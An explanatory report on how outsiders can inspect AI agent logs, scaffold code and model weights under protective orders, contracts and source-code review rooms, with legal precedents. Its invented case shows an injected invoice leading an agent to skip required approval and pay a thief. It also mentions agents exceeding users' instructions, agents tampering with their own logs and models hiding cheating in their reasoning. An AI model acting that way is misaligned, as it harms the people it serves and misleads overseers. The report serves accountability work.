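# Outside inspection of AI agent logs and model internals under confidentiality

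## What outsiders need to see and what must stay secret

In an outside inspection of an AI system, people who do not work for its developer examine material the developer keeps secret: the records of what the system did, the code around it, and sometimes the model itself. Courts have long arranged similar inspections of ordinary software, letting an opposing party's expert read confidential source code under a protective order that limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. AI developers, evaluators and governments are now working out equivalents for AI.

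An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions over many steps, such as reading a web page, querying a database, sending an email or moving money. Agents make outside inspection harder because the cause of a problem may lie in any of those steps, and much of the evidence is in records that few people outside the developer ever see. Such cases have already been reported. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who describe agents acting independently of users' instructions. *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI after 700 AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

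### One wrongful payment

In an invented example, a parts wholesaler gives an agent access to its email, accounting software and bank account, and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices when they fall due and to ask a manager before paying anyone new. An invoice for $48,200 arrives, apparently from a long-standing supplier, with new bank details at the foot of the PDF. In its reasoning text (the working a model writes before it acts, which developers often hide from customers), the agent notes that the supplier is known and the amount matches the purchase order. It treats the new bank details as an update to an existing record and concludes that it needs no approval. The agent edits the supplier's record and sends the payment. The PDF was written by a thief, and three weeks later the real supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid.

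Several people could be at fault here, and each theory needs different evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, surrounding code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met along the way) and cognitive errors, by which they mean observable slips in reading, understanding, choosing or acting. They then match each cause to the records that would reveal it. For the wholesaler's payment, the list comes out something like this:

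| Record | What an investigator would look for |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every run) and the wholesaler's own wording. Does "anyone new" cover an old supplier with a new account? |
| Reasoning text | The step that treated a changed account as a routine update |
| Tool calls and results | The PDF exactly as the agent received it, the edit to the supplier's record, the payment order, and the login behind each |
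| Scaffold code and its logs | Whether the approval check compared suppliers' names and ignored account numbers |
| Monitoring alerts | Whether a filter flagged the PDF, and whether anyone looked |
| Version and settings | Which model ran, and with what random seed, so that someone can rerun the case |
| Model internals | How the model processed the line about the new bank |

The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Model internals are the model's weights (its learned numbers) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). The agent log consists of instructions, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and outputs.

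A real log can be much bigger. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts in *Beyond Predictable Paths* to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list adds every read and write to the agent's memory, every message between agents, the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task, and how much autonomy the agent exercised compared with how much its designers intended. They also want the identity behind each tool call, because an agent using the finance director's login has different permissions from an agent with its own account.

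No single party holds all this. The wholesaler has its own instruction and ledger, the developer has the reasoning text, and the bank has the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same split in retail, where a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol closes part of the gap. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that the protocol records what each participant saw in a disputed transaction, but that this doesn't help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. If the wholesaler's agent had passed the invoice to a second agent for payment, an investigator would need both logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) makes the same point about any agent that continues another's work.

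### Four kinds of secret

Nobody can simply publish these records, and the reason depends on whom a leak would hurt.

The developer could lose trade secrets, meaning information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The system prompt, the scaffold code and the model's design would probably all qualify. Data that seems minor can also reveal secrets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that an outsider who sees log-probabilities (the odds a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment) may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture.

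Other material would be dangerous if it leaked, regardless of its value to a competitor. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Details of the safeguards can also help people get around them. If the filter in the payment case passes any PDF that scores below some threshold, a thief who learns the threshold can redraft the next invoice until it gets through. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about evaluators who are allowed to retrain a model or probe its filters, because the evaluators' working notes become a list of ways around the safeguards.

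Inspection can also expose the private information of users and bystanders. The wholesaler's log contains the supplier's bank details and very likely other people's correspondence, and none of those people agreed to an inspection. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists the privacy risk to such people separately from the security risk to the company.

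Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An inspector who plans to try fifty doctored invoices on the wholesaler's agent should not share them in advance.

A safeguard that protects one of these secrets may not protect the others. A protective order that keeps scaffold code from competitors still lets several lawyers see the supplier's bank details. De-identification, which removes or masks details that would identify a person, leaves the system prompt readable, and in this case it might also mask the changed account number, which is the evidence. A non-disclosure agreement binds the evaluator who signs it but does not stop an intruder who steals that evaluator's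 password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes this risk among its seven categories of threat.

A safeguard for one secret can expose another. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers and recording every file an evaluator opens and every operation they run. This is a sensible way to protect the weights, but it also gives the developer a list of everything the evaluator tried.

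Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a developer needs to log from the information anyone eventually discloses. This distinction is useful because a developer can keep a full record without committing to release all of it. They also warn that where the law requires incident reports, an attacker might cause an incident solely to force the disclosure of confidential details.

### Who is asking, and what they can compel

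At least in the United States, an opposing litigant has strong tools. If the wholesaler sues the developer in federal court, it gets discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The federal rules, reprinted in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), allow discovery of anything relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged (as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer are) and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. In a dispute over $48,200, a judge would probably order the developer to produce the log but hesitate to order it to produce the weights. The wholesaler may ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic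 records, and it can subpoena the bank, which is not a party. Trade secrecy does not automatically defeat a request. The court may forbid disclosure or order it "only in a specified way", and the tiers of confidentiality in protective orders grew from that power.

Parties must also preserve relevant records once they anticipate a lawsuit. Lawyers call the loss or destruction of such evidence spoliation. Under Rule 37(e), if electronic data is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data cannot be replaced, the court may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The court may impose harsher penalties only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. It may then presume that the lost data was unfavourable to that party (an adverse inference) or decide the whole case against it.

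The duty to preserve does not cover records deleted on an ordinary schedule before anyone expects a lawsuit. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. The wholesaler learned of the theft after three weeks, so a 30-day schedule would leave nine days to get a letter to the developer.

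What a regulator can demand depends on its statute, and statutes vary widely. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that Europe's data protection authorities have broad power to test for compliance with privacy law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a provider might satisfy the wording with a log that omits an edit that redirected a payment. Public authorities can also go to court, as California has done, and seek evidence as litigants.

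Evaluators are outside organisations that test or review a developer's systems, usually by agreement. Under such an agreement, they see what it gives them and cannot compel the developer to show more. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice improves their position somewhat. Hurel and colleagues quote its commitment to "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about one week.

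Accident investigators look for the cause of an accident to prevent it from happening again, and leave blame to others. Aviation is the usual model for this approach. With such investigators in mind, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs, hand them over on request, and allow supervised access to the model itself after severe incidents. Developers can decline these recommendations unless a law gives investigators the power to compel them.

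### Levels of access

Evaluators classify their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, and Casper and colleagues give the standard definitions. With black-box access, an inspector can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the log-probabilities. In later usage, it can also include limited adjustments, such as retraining the model on the inspector's own data. White-box access gives the inspector all the internals, including weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and the freedom to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", in which the inspector can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. Their term "outside-the-box" covers documents, source code, training data and deployment details.

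People don't use these labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning text under black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same three-level scheme, put it under grey-box. In the payment case, the reasoning text is the best available clue to why the money moved, but an agreement that promises only "black-box access" leaves it unclear whether inspectors may see that text. Naming the reasoning text in the agreement is safer.

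The levels also describe access to a model, not to the history of one run. With black-box access, an inspector could send the wholesaler's agent those fifty doctored invoices and count how many it pays. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this level of access. But the count would not establish what happened on the day of the theft. The inspector needs the log for that, and even full white-box access to the weights would not provide it.

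### Complete, authentic, intelligible

Any arrangement for inspection has to answer three questions: is the record complete, is it authentic, and can the inspector understand it?

A log's completeness is easiest to check when someone else holds a matching record. If a bank's records show a payment and the log has no tool call for it, something is missing from the log. Only the developer, or whoever hosts the model, has a copy of the reasoning text, so an outsider would struggle to notice if forty lines were missing. The developer may not be the only source of gaps. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules can design an attack to stay out of the reports.

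To establish authenticity, the inspector needs to know that the system wrote the log at the time and that the model on the inspection computer is the one that made the payment. Cen and Alur see an advantage in black-box testing here, because auditors can attribute an answer to a particular system more confidently than they can attribute other kinds of evidence. The advantage depends on the developer connecting the auditor to the right system. Developers update models often, and the next month's version might refuse the thief's invoice every time.

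Even a complete and genuine record can be hard to understand. A log may record the coordinates of a click on a web page but not that the click landed on "approve". Activations are long lists of numbers that take specialist tools to interpret. Reasoning text is easy to trust too much because it is in plain English. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite research showing that penalising a model for writing about cheating on its tasks can produce a model that still cheats but no longer writes about it. An investigator who reads "known supplier, no approval needed" in the reasoning has a good lead on why the agent paid the thief, but would still want to rerun the case with that line of the PDF removed.

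## Tiered protective orders: who may see what

If the wholesaler sued over its $48,200, the developer would have to produce records it has never shown a customer, and it would want a protective order first. American technology lawyers usually start from a template. The best known is the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose district includes Silicon Valley. It also covers trade secrets and other highly sensitive information. EDRM (2026), an organisation for people who work with electronic evidence, dates the current version to February 2022.

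Courts also use the template outside patent cases. In *Doe v. Kaiser Found. Health Plan*, a privacy suit by patients against a healthcare group, Magistrate Judge Kang (2023) used it largely because the patients wanted source code. Kang treated its terms as presumptively reasonable, so a party that wants to change a term must show the specific harm that keeping it would cause.

### The three tiers

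Whoever produces a document chooses its label. "Confidential" covers anything that qualifies for protection under the federal rules. "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only" is for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure would create "a substantial risk of serious harm" that less restrictive measures could not prevent. The optional third label, "Highly Confidential – Source Code", applies the same test to code, its revision history, and formulas and specifications that describe the algorithms in detail.

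Confidential material can go to the wholesaler's owner, its lawyers and experts, and any employees who need it for the case. The attorneys'-eyes-only tier excludes the business people, leaving the outside law firm, experts who have passed a vetting procedure, the court, support staff such as court reporters, and anyone who already had the document. The parties may also admit named in-house lawyers who play no part in competitive decisions. The source-code tier excludes those in-house lawyers too, and the remaining readers must read the code in a supervised room on an offline computer.

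*An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that protective orders have tiers because litigators need the other side's secrets to argue the case, but the people who make a rival's business decisions should not see them.

Experts, employees and support staff sign an undertaking before they read anything. Each signer declares under penalty of perjury that they have read the order, acknowledges that a breach could bring punishment for contempt, and accepts the court's authority over them even after the case ends. They may use the material only for the lawsuit. The restrictions also cover summaries and excerpts, so an expert's notes on a log are protected. The duty of confidentiality has no end date, and within 60 days of the end of the case each side must return or destroy what it received and certify in writing that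 it has done so. Lawyers may keep archive copies of their filings and working papers.

### Vetting the expert

The wholesaler's lawyers will need an expert who can read an agent log, and at the top two tiers the developer may object to their choice. The lawyers must send the developer the expert's name, home city, CV and current employer. They must also list everyone who has paid or funded the expert for work in the field, and every case in which the expert has testified, over the past five years. The developer then has 14 days to object in writing, with detailed grounds, and the two sides must talk within seven days of the objection. If they cannot agree, the wholesaler's lawyers must ask the court for permission to use the expert, but the developer must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the lawyers' need for this expert.

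The order's definition of an expert excludes past and current employees of either party or of a party's competitor, and anyone who expects to become one. The Kaiser patients wanted to delete that exclusion, but Kang refused, pointing out that more than two million people in the United States have computing degrees. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, because many of the people who know how agents fail have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

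The vetting clause has already been used to exclude a prominent AI researcher, the University of Chicago computer scientist Ben Zhao. A group of artists suing Stability AI and other companies over image generators chose him as their expert. His team makes Glaze and Nightshade, tools that alter digital artwork so that a model trained on it makes mistakes. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025) barred him from seeing material in the top two tiers.

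In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the magistrate judge, Lisa Cisneros, found Zhao "in functional competition" with the companies because the tools make their models less reliable. She rejected the artists' argument that an academic who lives on grants competes with nobody. Cisneros accepted that the two tools were essentially finished, but Zhao had not agreed to stop building others while the case ran. Zhao's promise to keep the material confidential was not enough, because even an honest expert cannot fully separate what they learn in a case from what they know afterwards. Since Zhao's presence carried a risk, the artists had to show that nobody else could do the job, but one of Zhao's former students was already serving as an expert in a similar case. The district judge left the ruling in place that August.

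A developer could use the same reasoning to object to almost any good evaluator, whose job is to make models fail. A reasonable reply is that Zhao's tools damage models without their makers' consent, while an evaluator typically reports flaws so that the developer can fix them. But nobody knows yet whether a judge would accept that distinction. An order for an agent case should therefore state that testing AI systems for weaknesses does not by itself make someone a competitor.

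The model order also has an optional "prosecution bar", which restricts who may work on patent applications. A lawyer who has studied a rival's secret designs could write a client's patent claims to cover them, perhaps without meaning to. Under the bar, anyone who reads material in the top two tiers may not work on patent applications on the same subject from the day they first get access until two years after the case finally ends. They may still help to challenge other people's patents.

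### Challenging a label

A developer that wants to avoid close scrutiny can stamp everything with the highest label. The order forbids "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized" labelling and exposes parties who do it to sanctions, but the practice is common. In the same court's *Discovery Order* (2024) in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson remarked that litigants often label every non-public document "Confidential" and anything potentially sensitive "Attorneys' Eyes Only".

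The other side can challenge a label at any time. It sends written notice identifying each label it disputes and why, and the two sides must speak within 14 days, by voice rather than email. If the talks fail, the party that applied the label must go to court to defend it within 21 days of the notice, or within 14 days of both sides agreeing that talking won't help, whichever comes first. If it misses the deadline, the label lapses automatically. If it files, it carries the burden of persuasion, and everyone treats the material as labelled until the judge rules.

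These rules work better for a dispute over forty documents than for an agent log, which might have forty thousand entries, because the challenger has to give notice of each label it disputes. The order does require the producing party to label only the parts that qualify, where practical. For agent logs, the parties should agree on labels by type of field (system prompt, tool call, tool result) before production, so that one challenge can settle the label for a whole type.

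Hixson also rejected several extra restrictions that Meta wanted, including a rule that no protected document, even at the lowest tier, could leave the United States. Hixson called this rule unreasonable but was potentially open to a geographic limit on a narrowly defined class of material that posed genuine security risks. Model weights would be an obvious candidate for such a limit.

Newer disputes concern the reviewers' own tools. Reading forty thousand log entries by eye is slow, so reviewers may want another AI model to search them, which may mean sending one company's secrets to another company's servers. Defendants in *Litton v. Roblox* asked to add limits on AI tools to the model order. According to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026), Kang refused because a standing order of the court already dealt with the subject.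 An opinion piece published by EDRM criticises the ruling for following the template too strictly. In Colorado, both sides in *Morgan v. V2X* agreed that their order should address AI tools but disagreed about how far it should go. The law firm Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* reports that the judge there focused on tools that may keep the data, pass it on or train on it. For agent logs, running a model on the reviewers' own closed system would avoid most of that risk.

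### Why people obey

A protective order is a judge's command, so breaking it can be contempt of court. The judge can also make the offender pay the other side's legal costs, exclude evidence, treat disputed facts as proved, or in extreme cases decide the lawsuit. Lawyers who break the order can also face professional discipline and lose their licence.

The best-documented breach happened in the patent litigation between Apple and Samsung. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014) gives the timeline. In March 2012 Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, posted an expert report to a file-sharing site and emailed download instructions to more than 90 Samsung employees. A junior lawyer had failed to black out all of the confidential terms on which Apple licensed patents from Nokia, Ericsson and others. The report eventually reached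 more than 200 people who had no right to see it. The junior lawyer noticed the mistake that December and told two senior colleagues. The firm asked one recipient to delete one email but did not tell Apple or Nokia.

The disclosure came to light in June 2013 when, by Nokia's account, a Samsung executive recited the terms of the Apple licence in negotiations and explained that "all information leaks". The executive later claimed to have been bluffing with an estimate from public sources. Nokia went to court on 1 July, but Quinn Emanuel did not notify Apple until 1 August, more than seven months after one of the firm's lawyers had found the error.

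The magistrate judge, Paul Grewal, held that a breach needs no intent. He forgave the original mistake, which could happen to anyone, but punished the uncontrolled spread of the report and the failure to give notice. After reviewing more than 20,000 pages in private, he found Samsung's explanations about Nokia doubtful but was not persuaded of the more serious charge, that Samsung had used the terms in negotiations. Apple and Nokia had proposed much harsher penalties, including a ten-year ban on Quinn Emanuel acting against Nokia. Grewal ordered payment of their costs and the deletion of every copy.

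Grewal (2014), in *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. et al*, later set the amounts at $1,145,027.95 for Nokia and $893,825.77 for Apple, about $2.04 million in all, which Samsung and its lawyers owed together. Grewal did not reduce the award, even though it had emerged by then that Apple itself had accidentally put the Nokia terms on the public docket. The argument over Samsung's privileged documents about the leak lasted another year, until the court's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015) upheld a ruling that gave Nokia 92 of them.

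The court established in detail who had received the report and when, and it publicly made the offenders pay for the inquiry, which is a real deterrent for a law firm. But the protective order did nothing to detect the leak, and there might never have been an investigation if the executive had kept quiet. The payment covered only the cost of proving the leak.

### No right to look

A protective order controls how people handle material once they receive it, not whether they receive it. A party that agrees to the model order expressly keeps every other objection to producing a document.

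Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sought OpenAI's source code in their antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI. They alleged that the deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone had unlawfully shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok, and they wanted to use the code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok or several chatbots at once. In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas denied the request on 22 January. He found the code irrelevant because he could not see how it bore on whether Apple had excluded Grok unlawfully.

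Ray added that the request would have been disproportionate even if the code were relevant. Before ordering production of material this sensitive, the court would expect the requester to show that it had tried to get the information by other means. OpenAI had already produced technical documents describing the interfaces in question. It had also offered to agree that neither side would rely on source code as evidence, or that nobody would argue that the code made integration infeasible. The plaintiffs had accepted neither offer. The case has since narrowed. Katz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple in September on undisclosed terms, which OpenAI now wants to see.

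The wholesaler would have a stronger case for relevance, because a flaw in the approval check may have directly caused its loss. Its lawyers should still proceed in steps, asking first for the log, then for documents describing the check, then questioning an engineer under oath, and perhaps having an expert send test invoices to the same version of the agent. If those steps leave open whether the check compared account numbers, the request for the code becomes hard to refuse. Because each step gives a developer with something to hide another chance to stall, the first letter should demand that the developer preserve all of these records at once.

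### Sorting an agent's records

The model order predates lawsuits over agents, and one agent log can contain material from every tier. A reasonable allocation for the wholesaler's case would look like this:

| Record | Tier | Who reads it | Work bar for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, results and reasoning text from the disputed run; model version and settings; whether an alert fired | Confidential, with bystanders' details masked | The wholesaler's staff who need it, lawyers, experts | None |
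| System prompt; logs and reasoning text from many other runs | Attorneys' Eyes Only | Outside lawyers, vetted experts | 6 months |
| Scaffold code; filter rules and thresholds | Source Code | Outside lawyers and vetted experts, in a review room | 12 months |
| Weights and activations | Above all three tiers; no copy leaves the developer | Named experts, under supervision | 12 months |

The developer will probably want its reasoning text in the second tier or higher, because a rival with enough of it could train a model to imitate it. That is a fair worry when the logs cover a million runs, but the log of a single payment contains too little text for the worry to carry much weight. An attorneys'-eyes-only label would also keep the log from the wholesaler's bookkeeper, who may be the only person who knows that this supplier has never used that bank.

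Masking is necessary because the tiers were designed to prevent harm to businesses. The model order gives an outsider notice and 14 days to object before a party hands over the outsider's secrets, but only if that party had promised the outsider confidentiality. The supplier whose bank details are in the log probably has no such agreement with the developer. However, the changed account number should stay visible.

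The work bar deals with an evaluator who later takes a job at a rival laboratory, a case the model order does not fully cover. The order excludes experts who, when hired, expect to join a competitor, but its two-year bar applies only to patents, so an expert who changes plans a month later is bound only by the general duty of confidentiality. That duty is hard to enforce after a move. When eight employees left xAI for OpenAI, xAI sued, and a judge dismissed the case because xAI identified no misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. By July the court had dismissed the suit a second time and OpenAI was asking for $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. OpenAI has the same fear about its own staff and alleges that a former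 employee took files on an unreleased product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

A sensible bar would let the evaluator take a job with a rival but not work on the component they inspected. Someone who had read the filter rules of the wholesaler's developer, for example, could work on anything except the rival's filters for a year after last seeing those rules. A bar lasting two years from the end of a lawsuit makes sense for patents, which last for decades, but agent software can be out of date within months. Evaluators should stay free to test models and publish safety research during the bar, or few good ones would sign. They should also have to report a change of job, as the model order already suggests for in-house lawyers.

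### When a contract replaces the order

An evaluator's contract with the developer can copy all of the tiers, but it cannot make a leak punishable as contempt of court. If the evaluator leaked, the developer would have to sue for breach and would normally have to prove a loss to recover much. Under a protective order, Apple and Nokia recovered their costs because disclosing their licence terms was itself a violation, even though they could not prove that Samsung had used the terms after a judge compelled documents and testimony.

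The evaluator loses more than the developer when a contract takes the place of a court order. Under the model order, a judge decides whether a confidentiality label is justified, and the developer must defend the label within three weeks or lose it. A contract often lets the developer decide what is confidential and review anything the evaluator wants to publish. The developer could then hide a bad finding by calling it confidential, and the evaluator's only recourse would be to breach the contract and face a lawsuit.

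A clause restricting an evaluator's next job is also less certain to be enforceable. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, voids most contracts that restrain people from practising their profession, so a court there might refuse to enforce the clause even if the evaluator signed it willingly.

A contract can recover some of this by naming an outside arbitrator to rule on labels, adopting the 14-day and 21-day deadlines with automatic lapse, and setting a fixed payment for leaks so that nobody has to prove a loss. Developers have little reason to offer the first two terms unless a customer, insurer or regulator insists on them.

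## Source-code review rooms

The scaffold code of the wholesaler's agent belongs in the top tier of a protective order, so the wholesaler's expert has to travel to a supervised room to read it and doesn't receive a copy. Courts already use such rooms in AI cases. In the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the court allowed discovery of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

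### A day in the room

Section 9 of the Northern District of California's model order sets out the basic rules. By default the room is in the offices of the developer's lawyers, and the expert works there during business hours. The code is kept in a format the expert can reasonably read and search, on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or any other machine. In the payment case, the expert might search for every function that touches a supplier's bank details, then follow the calls to the approval check.

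The expert may not copy any code onto a drive or other device. Someone from the developer's side may watch, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code. This limit matters because an observer who notes which files the expert opens could work out the wholesaler's theory of the case.

Suppose the expert finds that the check compares suppliers' names but ignores their account numbers, and the wholesaler's lawyers want to show this to the judge. They may request paper copies of the limited portions they reasonably need for court filings, expert reports, depositions or trial, but not just to read the code elsewhere. The developer numbers and labels each page. If it thinks the request is too large, it can object, and the wholesaler's lawyers must then go to court to justify the request. When the dispute is over a confidentiality label, the developer must go to court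 to justify the label.

The lawyers keep paper copies of the code in a locked area, and nobody may scan them or type the code into a computer. If the lawyers use copies at a deposition, the developer collects them at the end of the day. The lawyers also keep a register of everyone who has inspected any of the code, on screen or on paper. An optional clause adds the dates and times of each visit. If the code leaked, an investigator could at least use the register to identify whom to question.

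### Phones, notes and page limits

Section 9 does not mention phones, note-taking or analysis software, so the parties often fight over them. Apple, a frequent defendant in patent cases, won most of one such dispute and lost another.

K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, a law firm's summary of a 2013 ruling, describes a dispute over source-code review rules that Apple mostly won. The court banned mobile phones and other recording devices from the review room after Apple promised to provide a landline. It also required the reviewers to do all their work, including their notes, on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. The court refused to let the plaintiff make electronic copies of code, and it required the side that wanted printouts to justify them.

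The phone ban is easy to defend, since a phone can photograph a screen in a second. Having reviewers keep their notes on Apple's computer is more troubling. Encryption helps if only the reviewers hold the key, but they still have to trust their opponent's machine. The notes of the wholesaler's expert might include the doctored invoices that the developer must not see in advance.

Apple lost a year later in another California federal court. K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* reports that Apple wanted the court to presume that any printing beyond 30 pages was excessive, and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10 percent of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected both numbers as arbitrary and let the plaintiff print whatever was "reasonably necessary". At about fifty lines to a page, 30 pages is 1,500 lines, which might not cover one function and everything it calls.

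Professional code examiners complain that these restrictions can make their work nearly impossible. One example in *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner*, which draws on Schulman's roughly twenty years of such work, is a copyright case in which an expert must compare two companies' programs. The protective order keeps the programs on isolated computers in different cities and forbids copying between them, so the expert has to compare samples using handwritten notes.

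Missing tools cause similar trouble. A company may provide its code in the files of a version-control system, which stores every past version of a program, but leave out the software needed to open them. Examiners who cannot install their own tools sometimes type small ones in by hand. Even when a tool works, its results may have to stay in the room. In a 2013 ruling in *Apple v. Samsung*, the court stopped Apple from printing the output of a program that lists the differences between two files, because the lists contained source code.

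Printing also reveals strategy, because the company that owns the code usually sees each printout first and can infer what the other side has found. Examiners therefore have a reason to delay their requests until the last minute. Schulman suspects that some restrictions exist mainly to waste the other side's time and money, but he also blames that side's lawyers for agreeing to terms without asking their own expert.

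Schulman has an interest in easier working conditions, but he concedes that some of the inconvenience is justified. For example, pasting a function's name into a search engine can leak a secret. Courts also tolerate a good deal of inconvenience. Schulman's case list in *Source Code & Software Patents* includes *Dynetix v. Synopsys*, a 2012 ruling that refused an expert round-the-clock access. His most useful advice is to have the expert read the draft order before the lawyers sign it.

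### What the Toyota review found

The best-known success of a review room is the inspection of Toyota's engine software before *Bookout v. Toyota*. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car sped up and would not stop. It hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In October 2013 a jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could set punitive damages, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy highly critical of the company.

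Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software (the programs built into machines), led the review for people suing Toyota. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes a team of seven engineers who worked in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012. Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, put the time with the code at about 18 months. Safety Research & Strategies gives more than 20 months, close to the whole period from the start of the review to the verdict. The room had five cubicles, and guards let nobody carry paper in or out or wear a belt or a watch. Barr's report was 800 pages long.

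The Camry's engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks, that were all supposed to keep running. One task controlled the throttle and also contained all five fail-safe modes meant to protect the driver if the throttle system failed. People at the trial called it "Task X" to keep its real name secret. Barr found that a single flipped bit in memory could stop a task, and that the "watchdog", the mechanism meant to detect this, could not do so for most tasks. If Task X stopped, the driver could lose throttle control and the fail-safes at once.

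Engineers then tested this on real cars. In one test, a Camry whose Task X had died accelerated past its cruise-control setting of 68 mph to more than 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The tests could cover only a tiny sample of possible failures, because 24 tasks, each either alive or dead, have about 16.8 million (2²⁴) combinations, and each task can die in thousands of different circumstances.

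NASA engineers had studied the software in 2010 for the US road-safety regulator and found no flaw they could connect to a runaway engine. Barr testified that the engineers had limited time, lacked some of the code and relied on what Toyota told them. According to Barr, Toyota told NASA that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors, but the 2005 Camry had no such hardware. Toyota also said the software used 41 percent of the stack, a critical area of memory, while Barr calculated 94 percent in the worst case.

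NASA never received the code for a second chip that monitored the first. Toyota did not have that code either, because its supplier Denso had written it, but Barr's team managed to review it. A similar gap could easily open in the payment case if the wholesaler's developer rents its model from another company. A room that holds only the developer's files would then lack the most important component, the model, and the wholesaler's lawyers would also need to subpoena the model's owner.

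The two reviews differed less than their violation counts make it seem. NASA counted 7,134 violations of the car industry's coding rules and Barr counted 81,514, but NASA checked only 35 rules, and only in the code it had. NASA also had not ruled out a software cause, and Barr's slides cite the pages of NASA's report that leave that possibility open.

Barr's team showed that the software could cause a car to run away, but not that it had done so in the Oklahoma crash. Barr claimed only that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. The software kept no record of such errors, and restarting the car erased the evidence. Engineers argued about Barr's conclusion in a mailing-list thread, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*. One contributor thought that Toyota's lawyers should have asked whether the crash recorder's data fitted Barr's sequence of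 events, and whether cruise control was on. Another asked how anyone could establish that the faults had not occurred in that crash.

Physical evidence filled part of the gap. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, credited the verdict partly to two skid marks, 150 and 25 feet long, which in his view proved that Bookout had been braking. The wholesaler's expert would similarly use the agent log to connect a flaw in the code to the payment that went wrong.

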